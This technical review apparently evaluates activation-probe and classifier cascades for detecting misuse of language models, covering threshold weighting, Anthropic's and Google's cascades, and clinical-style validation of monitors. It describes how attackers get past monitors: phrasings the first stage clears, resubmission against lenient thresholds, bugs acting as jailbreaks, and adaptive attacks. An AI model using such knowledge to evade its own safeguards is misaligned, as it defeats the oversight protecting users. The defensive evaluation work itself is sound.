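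The researchers set thresholds using only short harmless prompts and short attacks, so the relevant weights are 50 and 5. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, p is about 0.1%, and a missed attack counts as much as roughly 1,000 false alarms. If only 1 in a million is harmful, a missed attack counts as much as 100,000 false alarms under the same weights. A builder who copies these weights for a different kind of misuse may adopt a very different trade-off without noticing.

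Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the lower weight produced extremely high miss rates. They published the earlier results in an appendix, where the ranking is quite different.

| Monitor | Error, main results | Error, appendix | Appendix error recalculated with a miss weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% | 1.60% |
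| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% | 1.44% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.64% | 0.88% | 1.65% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.94% | 2.12% |
| Linear probe, mean | 6.18% | 1.63% | 3.77% |

The windowed attention probe moves ahead of both language models. The plain attention probe ties with Pro, even though it misses 92% of the attacks in long prompts. The windowed probe's new threshold cut its false positive rate on coding prompts from 0.7% to 0.21% but raised its miss rate on short attacks from 8.6% to 16.7%.

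The last column is needed because the appendix's published errors, like the main ones, don't match the stated weights. They fit a weight of 0.4 for misses. With the stated weight of 1, both language models again beat the windowed probe. Ranking monitors therefore means little without the weights, and readers should check that the stated weights reproduce the published results.

### Cascades with one or two thresholds

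A builder can use different values of p for different decisions. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything at a low threshold, since a false alarm there only leads to a second check. A more accurate model then examines the flagged cases and applies a higher threshold for refusals.

The simplest cascade has one threshold for the cheap monitor. Exchanges below it count as harmless, and those above it go to the second model. Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study calculates the cost per exchange as

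total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless exchanges passed on. Harmful ones are too rare to affect the total. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model, the second model costs 100% and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%.

In that study, the second stage was a copy of the monitored model, fully retrained as a classifier. Either a moving-average probe or a model with one retrained layer, used as the first stage, cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The probe was the best first stage when total compute had to stay below 5% of the full classifier's.

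With two thresholds, the first monitor can also flag cases by itself. Kramár and colleagues' cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Flagging high scores directly can catch an attack that the probe detects but the language model doesn't.

The upper threshold saves little computation when harm is rare, because few exchanges should be flagged automatically. If the probe in the example flagged the top 0.1% of a million exchanges by itself, it would save 1,000 calls to the language model, but more than 900 of those flags would be false alarms that no second model had checked. Two thresholds make more sense on test data with many attacks, or when the probe is very reliable at high scores.

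### Why the two models should make different mistakes

How much a cascade improves accuracy depends on whether its two models make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language models that search for security weaknesses, states that if the mistakes are independent and both models must flag a case, their detection rates multiply and so do their false positive rates.

Suppose a probe detects 90% of harmful exchanges with a false positive rate of 5%, and a language model detects 90% with a false positive rate of 1%. The table compares the case where the two models make mistakes independently with the opposite extreme, where the probe forwards every exchange that the language model would flag.

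| Set-up | Calls to language model | Harmful caught | False alarms | Net benefit at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | −11 |
| Cascade, independent mistakes | 50,085 | 81 | 500 | 76 |
| Cascade, same mistakes | 50,085 | 90 | 9,999 | −11 |

If the probe and the language model make independent mistakes, the cascade cuts false alarms by 95% but misses nine more harmful exchanges. At p = 1% this is an excellent tradeoff, though a builder who cares more about misses could lower the probe's threshold. If the two models make the same mistakes, the cascade saves computation but is no more accurate than the language model alone.

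*Agentic Security* warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends a second stage that comes from a different provider or uses a different kind of evidence. A probe and a text classifier use partly different evidence, because the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text.

### Which cases to pass on

McKenzie and colleagues' cascade sends the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then averages the two models' scores. They used the median instead of a probability of 0.5 because their probes were poorly calibrated. The cascade beat either monitor alone across a range of budgets. It improved on the probe even when the second model was a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which alone did worse than the probe.

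But half the cases in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly between the two groups. When only 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, the median falls among ordinary exchanges. Sending the middle 10% to the language model would give it 100,000 exchanges to check, probably including fewer than ten of the harmful ones, since a useful probe gives most harmful exchanges high scores. On live traffic, a builder should instead send cases from near the top of the ranking.

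In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) object to using uncertainty at all, because it doesn't show whether the second model would do any better. In one of their examples, a probe correctly gave a medical report on a wrist scan a low score, but the uncertainty rule still sent the report to a language model, which wrongly called it high-stakes. In another, the probe wrongly rated a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes with high confidence, so the conversation wasn't sent to the language model, which would have corrected the mistake.

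Their alternative is to train another small probe to predict how much the second model would help:

v = (second model's probability for the correct answer) − (probe's probability for the correct answer)

A positive v means that using the second model's score brings the prediction closer to the truth. The researchers calculated v on labelled examples, trained the extra probe to predict it from activations, and sent the cases with a high predicted v to the second model. With Gemma 3 27B as the second model and up to 35% of cases sent to it, this raised the AUROC by 4 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 over McKenzie and colleagues' rule.

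The method also guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the share of cases passed on stays within budget. It tests thresholds in order, starting with the strictest, and accepts one only if it passes on so few labelled cases that this would rarely happen if the true share were over budget. Suppose the limit is 5%, the required confidence is 90%, and the builder has 1,000 calibration cases. The method accepts a threshold only if it sends on at most 40 of them, because a slightly higher count could easily occur by chance even if the true share were above 5%.

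The guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the calibration data. Pona and colleagues used balanced test sets like those of McKenzie and colleagues, so their thresholds would need recalibrating before use. Pona and colleagues also offer a guarantee on accuracy, but it would be of little use here because, in the example, a monitor that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

### Google's cascade of a probe and a language model

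Kramár and colleagues combined their windowed attention probe with prompted Gemini models. To find good pairs of thresholds, they started with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe clear the lowest-scoring prompts and flag the highest-scoring ones, at each step choosing the change that added the least error per language-model call avoided. Some changes reduced the error because the probe was right about prompts the language model misjudged.

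The best combination of the probe and Flash passed about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either alone. A cheaper setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At every cost, combining the probe with Flash did at least as well as combining it with the more expensive Pro, even though the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

These results are less certain than they sound. The error bars are wide, and those of most settings overlap. The best setting passes 8% of cases to the second model according to the paper's main chart, but about 3% according to an appendix. The researchers also plotted the results by trying different thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because only one setting varied, but picking the lowest point on a noisy curve usually makes that setting look somewhat better than it is.

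The share of cases passed on would probably also be smaller in live traffic, where most requests are ordinary, because the test data contained thousands of attacks and many harmless security questions. Those are the prompts most likely to get intermediate scores.

If a fixed budget falls between what two pairs of thresholds require, a builder could choose randomly between the pairs for each prompt. Kramár and colleagues warn against this for misuse monitoring, because an attacker could resend a request until it was checked against the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error does not require random choice.

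### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built its cascade in stages, which shows where the compute savings came from. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues began with a single external classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. They then built a cascade of two external classifiers. The first screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and was about three times as large.

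That cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer model and more efficient software. The small classifier processed every exchange, so it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation. Replacing it with a probe would remove most of that computation.

The researchers trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They compared it with the two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds so that each of the three refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the small classifier and almost as few as against the Haiku classifier. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

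Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two external classifiers, even though the small classifier costs far more than the probe. This is probably because the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two external classifiers did. A low correlation helps only if the probe is also accurate, as it was here, because random scores would correlate poorly with the classifier's too.

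The combined score is a weighted average of the two monitors' scores. For this comparison, the researchers chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through on the test set, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the combination of the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. In the same offline tests, a cascade of these two monitors was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation.

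In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as the model writes. When the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore still affects the final score after a case is passed on. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.2, so the system can flag an exchange that the classifier alone would label harmless.

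| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. Much of this saving comes from the probe, which cut the cascade's compute by a factor of about 8. But the single classifier is an old baseline. If the updated Haiku classifier alone uses a third as much compute as that baseline, as the researchers' figures imply, the final system uses about 14 times less than running the updated classifier on everything.

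The final system's live-traffic figures come from a trial between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which it scored real exchanges without acting on the results. The paper contrasts the final system's refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for an earlier system, but the single classifier and the first cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, so in a million exchanges the final system would give about 55,000 a second look and refuse 500. If 100 were harmful and the probe sent all of them on, about 0.18% of second looks, or one in 550, would find a harmful exchange. That would be worthwhile at p = 0.1%, as long as a second look is little enough of a burden to justify that threshold. At p = 1%, the refusals do more good than harm if at least 5 of the 500 are correct. The paper doesn't say how many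 were correct, so nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The paper describes this system as the most robust of the four. But even if it were just as vulnerable as the first cascade, testers would have found at most one weakness about half the time. The evidence suggests that the probe let the system run on much less compute without obviously weakening it, which is a substantial result in itself.

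All these figures are Anthropic's own. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested versions of the system, but the paper doesn't report their results separately. It does report that experts outside the paid testing programme used automated tools and considerable effort to break the first cascade with attacks that worked across many questions.

Anthropic seems to have kept using this design. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 as a probe that screens all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language model classifier. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" among the model's protections, but this term could cover probes, external classifiers or both. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has also put probes into production.

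### Attacks that the first stage clears

The main danger of a cascade is that the second model never checks what the first stage clears. If the probe clears 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges, even a perfect second model can catch only 90. An attacker who finds a phrasing that gets past the probe nine times out of ten reduces the system's detection rate for that phrasing to at most 10%.

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues found that some of their cascades did slightly better on test data than the strongest classifier alone. They attributed the improvement to the models' different mistakes, which let the weaker monitor remove more false alarms than correct flags. They warned that the advantage might disappear against real attackers, who can search for harmful inputs that the weaker monitor confidently scores as harmless.

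Anthropic's final system is harder to evade than a single check of the prompt because its probe keeps scoring while the model writes. An attacker has to keep the score low throughout the harmful reply. Pona and colleagues' extra probe can also correct some of the main probe's confident mistakes, but it reads the same activations, so an attack that distorts them might fool both.

Checking a random sample of cleared exchanges is a weak defence when harm is rare. If the probe clears 20 harmful exchanges among about 945,000, sending 1% of the cleared exchanges to the second model would require more than 9,000 extra calls and have only about a one in five chance of catching any of the harmful ones. Software faults can also let harmful exchanges bypass the second model. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in their infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, so a builder should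 test that the cases a probe passes on actually reach the second model.

The most direct way to keep the first stage from missing attacks is to set its threshold by how many attacks it catches and accept the resulting false alarms. For their cascade of external classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough for the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks their own testers collected. This works only to the extent that the collected attacks represent future ones. Kramár and colleagues' windowed probe missed far more attacks with new disguises than known jailbreaks.

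## Where clinical validation standards fail for AI monitors

Thresholds and cascades are only as reliable as the tests that produced their error rates. Medical researchers have detailed rules for testing prediction models, but they wrote those rules for models with a few dozen predictors, outcomes that hospitals record, and patients who don't try to fool the model. Monitors rarely meet these conditions. Applying the rules to monitors therefore relies mostly on inference, although a few experiments on probes test the underlying assumptions directly.

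### How many examples a probe needs

Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replace the traditional minimum of ten events per variable with a calculation for each new model. A model trained on too few patients gives predictions that are too extreme, and multiplying its weights by some factor S below 1 would correct this on average. The researchers recommend collecting enough data for S to be at least 0.9. The number of patients is

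n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here p is the number of weights and R² measures how well the researcher expects the model to fit. With 20 weights and an R² of 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 1,698 patients. The formula suits a typical clinical regression, which has few weights and no penalty on them, so each extra weight adds noise. Medical researchers often use less data than it recommends. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which 73% of logistic regression models had less data than the recommended minimum.

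A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights. If half the training examples are harmful, R² can't exceed 0.75, so an R² of 0.5 indicates a strong probe. At that value, the sample-size formula requires about 50,500 training examples. Tsatsos trained such a probe on 450 examples, enough for only 36 weights by the same formula. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.91 on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

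Some probes rank well with even less training data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, rather than only as many as the positives, raised the AUROC of the five best designs by about 0.05 on average. The researchers note that spam is an easy concept for a language model. They also kept only the emails that the model itself classified correctly, which probably made the task easier still.

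Harder tasks need far more labels, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how many. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 32 to a million examples, using 20 language models. On some public data sets, probes were already near their best with 32 labels. The researchers therefore built harder sets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and a false one about where someone served in the army. On the true-or-false task, this formula roughly describes the results for probes that read every layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

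1 − AUROC = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

D is the number of labels, N is the size of the language model in billions of parameters, and F is the error that remains however many labels the builder adds. For a model with 7 billion parameters, F is about 0.10. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.60 with 450 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.89 with 50,500. These estimates are typically off by 0.03.

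Wu and Wei found that a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best error, while a probe on the largest needed 240. Riley and colleagues' formula would instead require about 30 times as many examples for the largest model's probe at the same R², because that probe has about 30 times as many weights. A plausible reason the largest model's probe needed fewer labels is that a larger language model represents the difference between true and false statements more clearly, which leaves less for the probe to learn.

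Penalties and correlated activations also explain why a probe can manage with fewer examples than weights. Activations tend to vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A penalty on squared weights mostly restrains the probe in directions where the training examples hardly vary. Statisticians describe the result as an effective number of weights, roughly

Σⱼ vⱼ / (vⱼ + k)

where vⱼ is the amount of variation in direction j and k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 50 directions have v = 19k, so each counts as 0.95 of a weight, and the other 4,046 have v = k/99, so each counts as 0.01. The total is about 88. Putting 88 into the sample size formula would give about 1,100 examples instead of 50,500. This is only an illustration, because the formula's derivation assumes a regression without a penalty.

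### Why good ranking isn't enough

A penalty doesn't guarantee good calibration. Riley and colleagues warn that the builder has to estimate the right penalty from the same small data set, and that the estimate tends to be wrong when it matters most. If a model fits its training data unusually well by chance, the estimated shrinkage will be small. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, identify uncertainty in the estimated penalty as a source of unreliable models when samples are small. *To tune or not to tune*, a study of penalized logistic regression, cites evidence that calibration slopes in small data sets are close to 1 on average but vary widely, so a builder with only one data set can't rely on the average.

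*Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* attributes part of this to cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. Each training set is smaller than the full data set, so it seems to need a stronger penalty. The paper proposes sampling with replacement from the original data to create a larger data set, so that each training set is as large as the original data set. With 450 prompts and ten-fold cross-validation, the builder would draw 500.

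Tsatsos used a standard software package's default penalty instead of tuning it. Tyagi and Heimersheim did the same in their main results, because holding back examples for tuning would have used up scarce positive cases. Using a default avoids relying on a noisy estimate of the best penalty, but the monitor may still be overconfident or underconfident.

The sample size formula can also be too lenient at the high AUROCs that builders want. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, simulated unpenalized regressions with ten predictors. They looked for the smallest sample that gave an average calibration slope of at least 0.9 and no more than a 20% chance of a slope below 0.8. The formula gave about the right number or slightly too many at an AUROC of 0.70, but far too few at 0.90.

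| Share of patients with the outcome | Patients by the formula | Patients needed in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 652 | 1,095 |
| 10% | 366 | 693 |
| 20% | 255 | 482 |

The likely cause is that strong predictors can almost separate the two groups in a small sample, which also inflates a probe's weights. Half of the regressions that used the formula's sample size and had a 5% outcome rate showed signs of this near-separation. So the formula can greatly overstate how much data a probe needs to rank cases well, but using that much data wouldn't prove that the probe's probabilities are right.

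A better approach is to measure how many labeled examples the probe needs. The builder trains it on 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and plots both AUROC and calibration slope on data from a source left out of training. If either is still improving at 400, more labels are probably worth collecting. Each concept needs its own curve. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes or harmful conversations, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect whether an assistant followed its instructions.

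Correcting a probe's calibration with Platt scaling takes much less data than refitting the probe, and Riley and colleagues note the same of similar updates to clinical models. The largest sample size requirement then comes from estimating the overall outcome rate to within 0.05, which takes 385 cases when half are positive.

That margin of 0.05 is far too wide for live traffic. If 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the margin is 500 times the rate, and the same calculation gives a required sample of less than one exchange. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 960,000 randomly chosen, correctly labelled exchanges.

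### What the labels measure

A hospital can usually establish whether a patient died within 30 days, but whether an exchange with an AI was harmful depends on a policy, and researchers apply different policies. Wu and Wei hid harmful requests in documents and labeled these examples harmful even though the assistant refused. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories, then used a language model to check that the replies were harmful, because the rewriting could have made the requests innocent. An exchange in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request could therefore be labeled positive in one study and negative in the other, so their detection rates don't measure the same thing.

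In another of Wu and Wei's tasks, the same content appears twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't. The labels come from four public data sets, each with its own categories of harm. A monitor trained under one policy can become inaccurate when the company changes the policy, even if the traffic and the monitor stay the same.

Wrong labels distort a monitor's measured detection rate much more when harm is rare, so a labeller that is good enough for a balanced test set can be useless on live traffic. Suppose a language model labels the test data. It correctly labels 90% of harmful exchanges and mislabels 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, it labels 90 of those and about 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful. A perfect monitor would flag exactly the 100 harmful exchanges, but its measured detection rate would be 90/1,090, or about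 8%. With the same labeller and a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless exchanges, the perfect monitor's measured detection rate would be 99.9%.

Some medical outcomes also require judgement, such as the cause of a death or the reading of a scan. The usual precaution is to keep the people who assess the predictors from seeing the outcome, and vice versa. Studies often skip this precaution or don't report it. Dhiman and colleagues found that only 7 of 62 cancer studies reported that whoever assessed the predictors didn't know the outcome. For a monitor, the equivalent is to hide its scores from the people who label the cases.

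Builders often suspect that some of a monitor's apparent errors are labelling errors, as Kramár and colleagues do. If reviewers re-examine only the cases where the monitor and the label disagree, every correction favours the monitor, because they never check the cases where both are wrong. Reviewers should also re-examine a random sample of the agreements, without knowing whether the monitor and the label agreed on any given case.

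### When reviewers see only flagged cases

Studies of diagnostic tests can suffer from verification bias. Doctors may biopsy only the patients who screen positive, so the data contain almost no missed cancers. A company that reviews only the exchanges its monitor flags has the same problem. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful exchanges, reviewers will find those 90 and never learn of the other 10.

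The classic correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, requires verifying some of the negative cases as well. Reviewers label a random sample of the unflagged exchanges, and the builder scales up what they find:

detection rate = H / (H + U × h/m)

H is the number of harmful exchanges among those flagged, U is the number of unflagged exchanges, and h is the number of harmful exchanges in a sample of m unflagged ones. The method assumes that the choice of exchanges to review depends only on recorded information, such as the score. It fails if reviewers also look at exchanges because a user complained or the police called, unless the builder accounts for that.

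Even when its assumption holds, the method fails if missed exchanges are rare. In the example, the monitor leaves 989,911 exchanges unflagged, including ten it should have flagged. A sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges has about a 10% chance of including any of those ten. If it includes none, the number missed could still be as high as 297 at 95% confidence, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. If it includes one, the formula estimates 99 missed exchanges and a detection rate of 48%, although the true rate is 90%.

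Reviewers who sample mostly from exchanges just below the threshold will find more of the missed cases, but they will learn little about attacks that the monitor confidently scores as harmless. Live review can therefore establish a minimum number of harmful exchanges that the monitor misses, but rarely a maximum.

Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists. If one monitor finds 60 harmful exchanges, a second finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. This assumes that the monitors find cases independently. If they tend to miss the same exchanges, their lists will overlap more than they would under independence, and the estimate will be too low.

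A developer can also plant known harmful exchanges in the stream and count how many the system flags, which doctors can't do with patients. This test gives a precise detection rate for the planted attacks and covers the whole system, including the software between the monitor and the reviewer. It doesn't measure how well the system detects kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant.

### How large a test set must be

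If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, its true false positive rate r could still be above zero. The largest plausible value, at 95% confidence, is the one for which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

| Harmless cases with no false alarm | Highest plausible false positive rate | False alarms in a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
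| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Few published tests are large enough to confirm the low false positive rates that a deployed monitor needs. The plain attention probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged none of their 812 long harmless prompts, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 0.37%. Wu and Wei's test sets are unusually large, with 36,000 examples each, but only half of those are negative. Flagging none of the negatives in one set would show a false positive rate below about 1 in 6,000.

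The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 30,000 harmless cases come from 300 users who contributed 100 each, and the monitor's errors on the same user's cases have a correlation of 0.05 because those cases resemble each other. A standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. The 30,000 cases then provide only as much information as roughly 5,000 independent ones, so finding no errors only shows that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,700.

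Harmless cases are easy to collect because almost all live traffic is harmless. To measure false alarms, the builder can run the monitor on a large random sample and have people review only what it flags. The few harmful exchanges left unflagged barely change the count of harmless cases, which is the denominator of the false alarm rate. Reviewing only flagged cases is a serious problem for measuring detection, however, because it leaves out the harmful exchanges the monitor missed.

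The number of harmful cases in a validation set limits how precisely it can measure a monitor's detection rate. Half of the validation data sets in Dhiman and colleagues' review had 50 events or fewer. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) says that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 harmful exchanges, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

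*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* shows how to calculate the number of cases a study needs for precise estimates of calibration, AUROC and net benefit. The logic applies to monitors, but the calculations assume a sample that represents the people the model will serve. For a monitor, a representative sample of any feasible size would contain too few harmful cases to draw a calibration curve. Developers can instead measure the false positive rate on live traffic and the detection rate on a separate collection of attacks, then work out the consequences for a range of plausible base rates.

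Medical researchers distrust studies that compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers, because a test that separates these groups may do badly on people who come to a clinic with vague symptoms. Similarly, testing a monitor on blatant attacks will make it look better than it is. The builder should report the detection rate separately for blatant and borderline cases.

### Attackers who respond to the monitor

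External validation in medicine relies on next year's patients resembling this year's. They may be older or sicker, but they don't choose their symptoms to get past the model. Athletes who time their doses to pass drug tests are a partial exception, as are viruses that mutate so that a genetic test no longer detects them. Attackers on an AI system adapt to get past the monitor, as the athletes do with drug tests, but they can try again within seconds.

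The miss rate on a fixed test set is an average,

Σ q(x) × m(x)

where q(x) is the share of test attacks that are of kind x and m(x) is the monitor's miss rate for that kind. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the kinds that make up 99% of the test set, and 90% of a rare kind that makes up the remaining 1%. Its average miss rate is 1.9%. If attackers discover the rare kind and switch to it, the miss rate becomes 90%, although neither the monitor nor any m(x) has changed. A larger test set would measure the 1.9% more precisely and be no better protection, because the attackers choose q(x).

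If each variation of a request has an independent 2% chance of getting past a monitor, an attacker who tries 50 variations has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A clinical model's error rate per patient describes its performance well because each patient usually has one outcome. For a monitor, the error rate per attacker can matter more than the error rate per request, and it depends on how many attempts the system allows before it blocks an account.

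Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Even their test of adaptive attacks uses a fixed set of attacks. They first had a language model revise each attack repeatedly in response to feedback, but this was no more effective than a single rewrite, so they used single rewrites in the final data set. That result may reflect the limits of their automated attacker, and a skilled person might still benefit from feedback.

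The effort an attack takes is a more informative measure. The builder can report how many hours and attempts testers needed, what they knew about the system, and how much feedback they got. Anthropic, for example, reported one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. If those attempts were a random sample, the true rate would be below about 1 in 42,000 at 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to attempts like those the testers made, and someone who learns of one working method can use it every time.

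### Monitors that change what they measure

An accurate clinical model can appear to fail when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of death for 1,000 patients, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Only 150 die, so the model seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If someone lowered its estimates to match the observed deaths, doctors would treat fewer patients and more would die.

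A monitor changes its own data by removing the attackers it catches. Suppose 100 people attack a system and the monitor catches 80, who lose their accounts. The next month, the 20 it missed are joined by 20 newcomers, and the monitor catches 16 of the newcomers. If it still misses the original 20, its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, even though neither the monitor nor the mix of new attackers has changed. Retraining on blocked exchanges would add little, since the monitor already recognises those attacks.

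A doctor can't observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, but a developer can let the language model finish a blocked reply without sending it, then have a reviewer judge whether it would have been harmful. This is harder for an AI agent that acts on other computers, because the developer would need to run the blocked action in a realistic simulated environment.

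Medical models also become less accurate as hospitals change their equipment, their treatments and the way they record diagnoses. Researchers usually respond by updating the model, starting with the constant and refitting the weights only if necessary. They can often do this slowly. Riley and colleagues, for example, illustrate updating with a model of children's body composition that might need revision in ten years. By contrast, Tsatsos notes that each of the four language models in his study had at least two successors within months.

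A new language model also changes the monitor's inputs, as if a hospital had replaced all its measuring instruments with ones that used unknown units. Probes sometimes still rank cases as well as before, but their old thresholds often stop working. If an independent validation study took years, as it does in medicine, its results would describe a system that no longer exists. However, the developer can run the same test prompts through the old and new models and compare the scores case by case, whereas a hospital can't measure last year's patients again.

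Wu and Wei fit their formulas to the smaller models in a family and predict the AUROC of a probe on the next larger one. The prediction is within 0.02 of the actual value in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. That helps a developer decide how many labels to buy, but it can't replace a test, because with an error of up to 0.05, a probe with a predicted AUROC of 0.95 could have an actual AUROC anywhere from 0.90 to 1.00.

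### A validation plan for a monitor

Before training anything, the developer should write down what counts as harmful, who will label it and which error rates would be acceptable. In the first tests, the developer leaves out one source of data at a time. Riley and colleagues advise against splitting clinical data at all, because a model learns more from the full data set and bootstrapping can estimate how much it overfits. For a monitor, an ordinary bootstrap underestimates overfitting because every resampled data set contains the same sources, so it can't show that a probe has learnt the style of one of them.

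Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also set thresholds on different kinds of harmless prompts from those used for testing, so that the thresholds couldn't fit the test data. Tsatsos chose each probe's layer using only the training groups, so the left-out group didn't influence the choice. Builders should choose penalties, aggregation rules and thresholds the same way. They should also report the worst source as well as the average, and be wary of narrow error bars. Tsatsos warns that his eight test results are not independent, because any two of the probes share most of their training data.

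The developer next tests the monitor on later traffic, training it and setting its threshold on exchanges up to the end of one month, testing it on the following month, then moving both dates forward and repeating. No user should appear in both the training and test data. Comparing the results with those from a random split of the same months shows how much performance the monitor loses as traffic changes, and therefore how often it needs attention.

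The monitor can then score live traffic without acting on it, as Anthropic's probe cascade did for a month. If it flags 500 of a million exchanges, reviewers can read all 500 and measure the false positive rate to within about 10% of its value. Testers can run planted attacks through the system at the same time. The trial will probably overstate the monitor's detection rate, because attackers see no refusals and so have no reason to change their methods.

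Adversarial testing should use the complete system with refusals switched on, so that testers get the same feedback as a real attacker. Ideally, they should also get more attempts than the system would normally allow. Once the developer has trained on the attacks these testers find, those attacks no longer count as test data, so a separate group of testers should supply the final test set. If a monitor will send its flags to a second model, the two should be tested together.

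Each new release of the monitored model needs a shorter version of the same checks. The developer runs the stored harmless prompts and attacks through the new model, resets the threshold and recalibrates the scores. The harmless set must be large enough to reveal a change that matters. If the false positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, flags in 30,000 harmless cases rise from about 30 to 60, which is hard to miss. In 3,000 cases they rise from about 3 to 6, which could easily be chance. Testers should also develop new attacks against the new model, because the stored ones test only whether old methods still fail.
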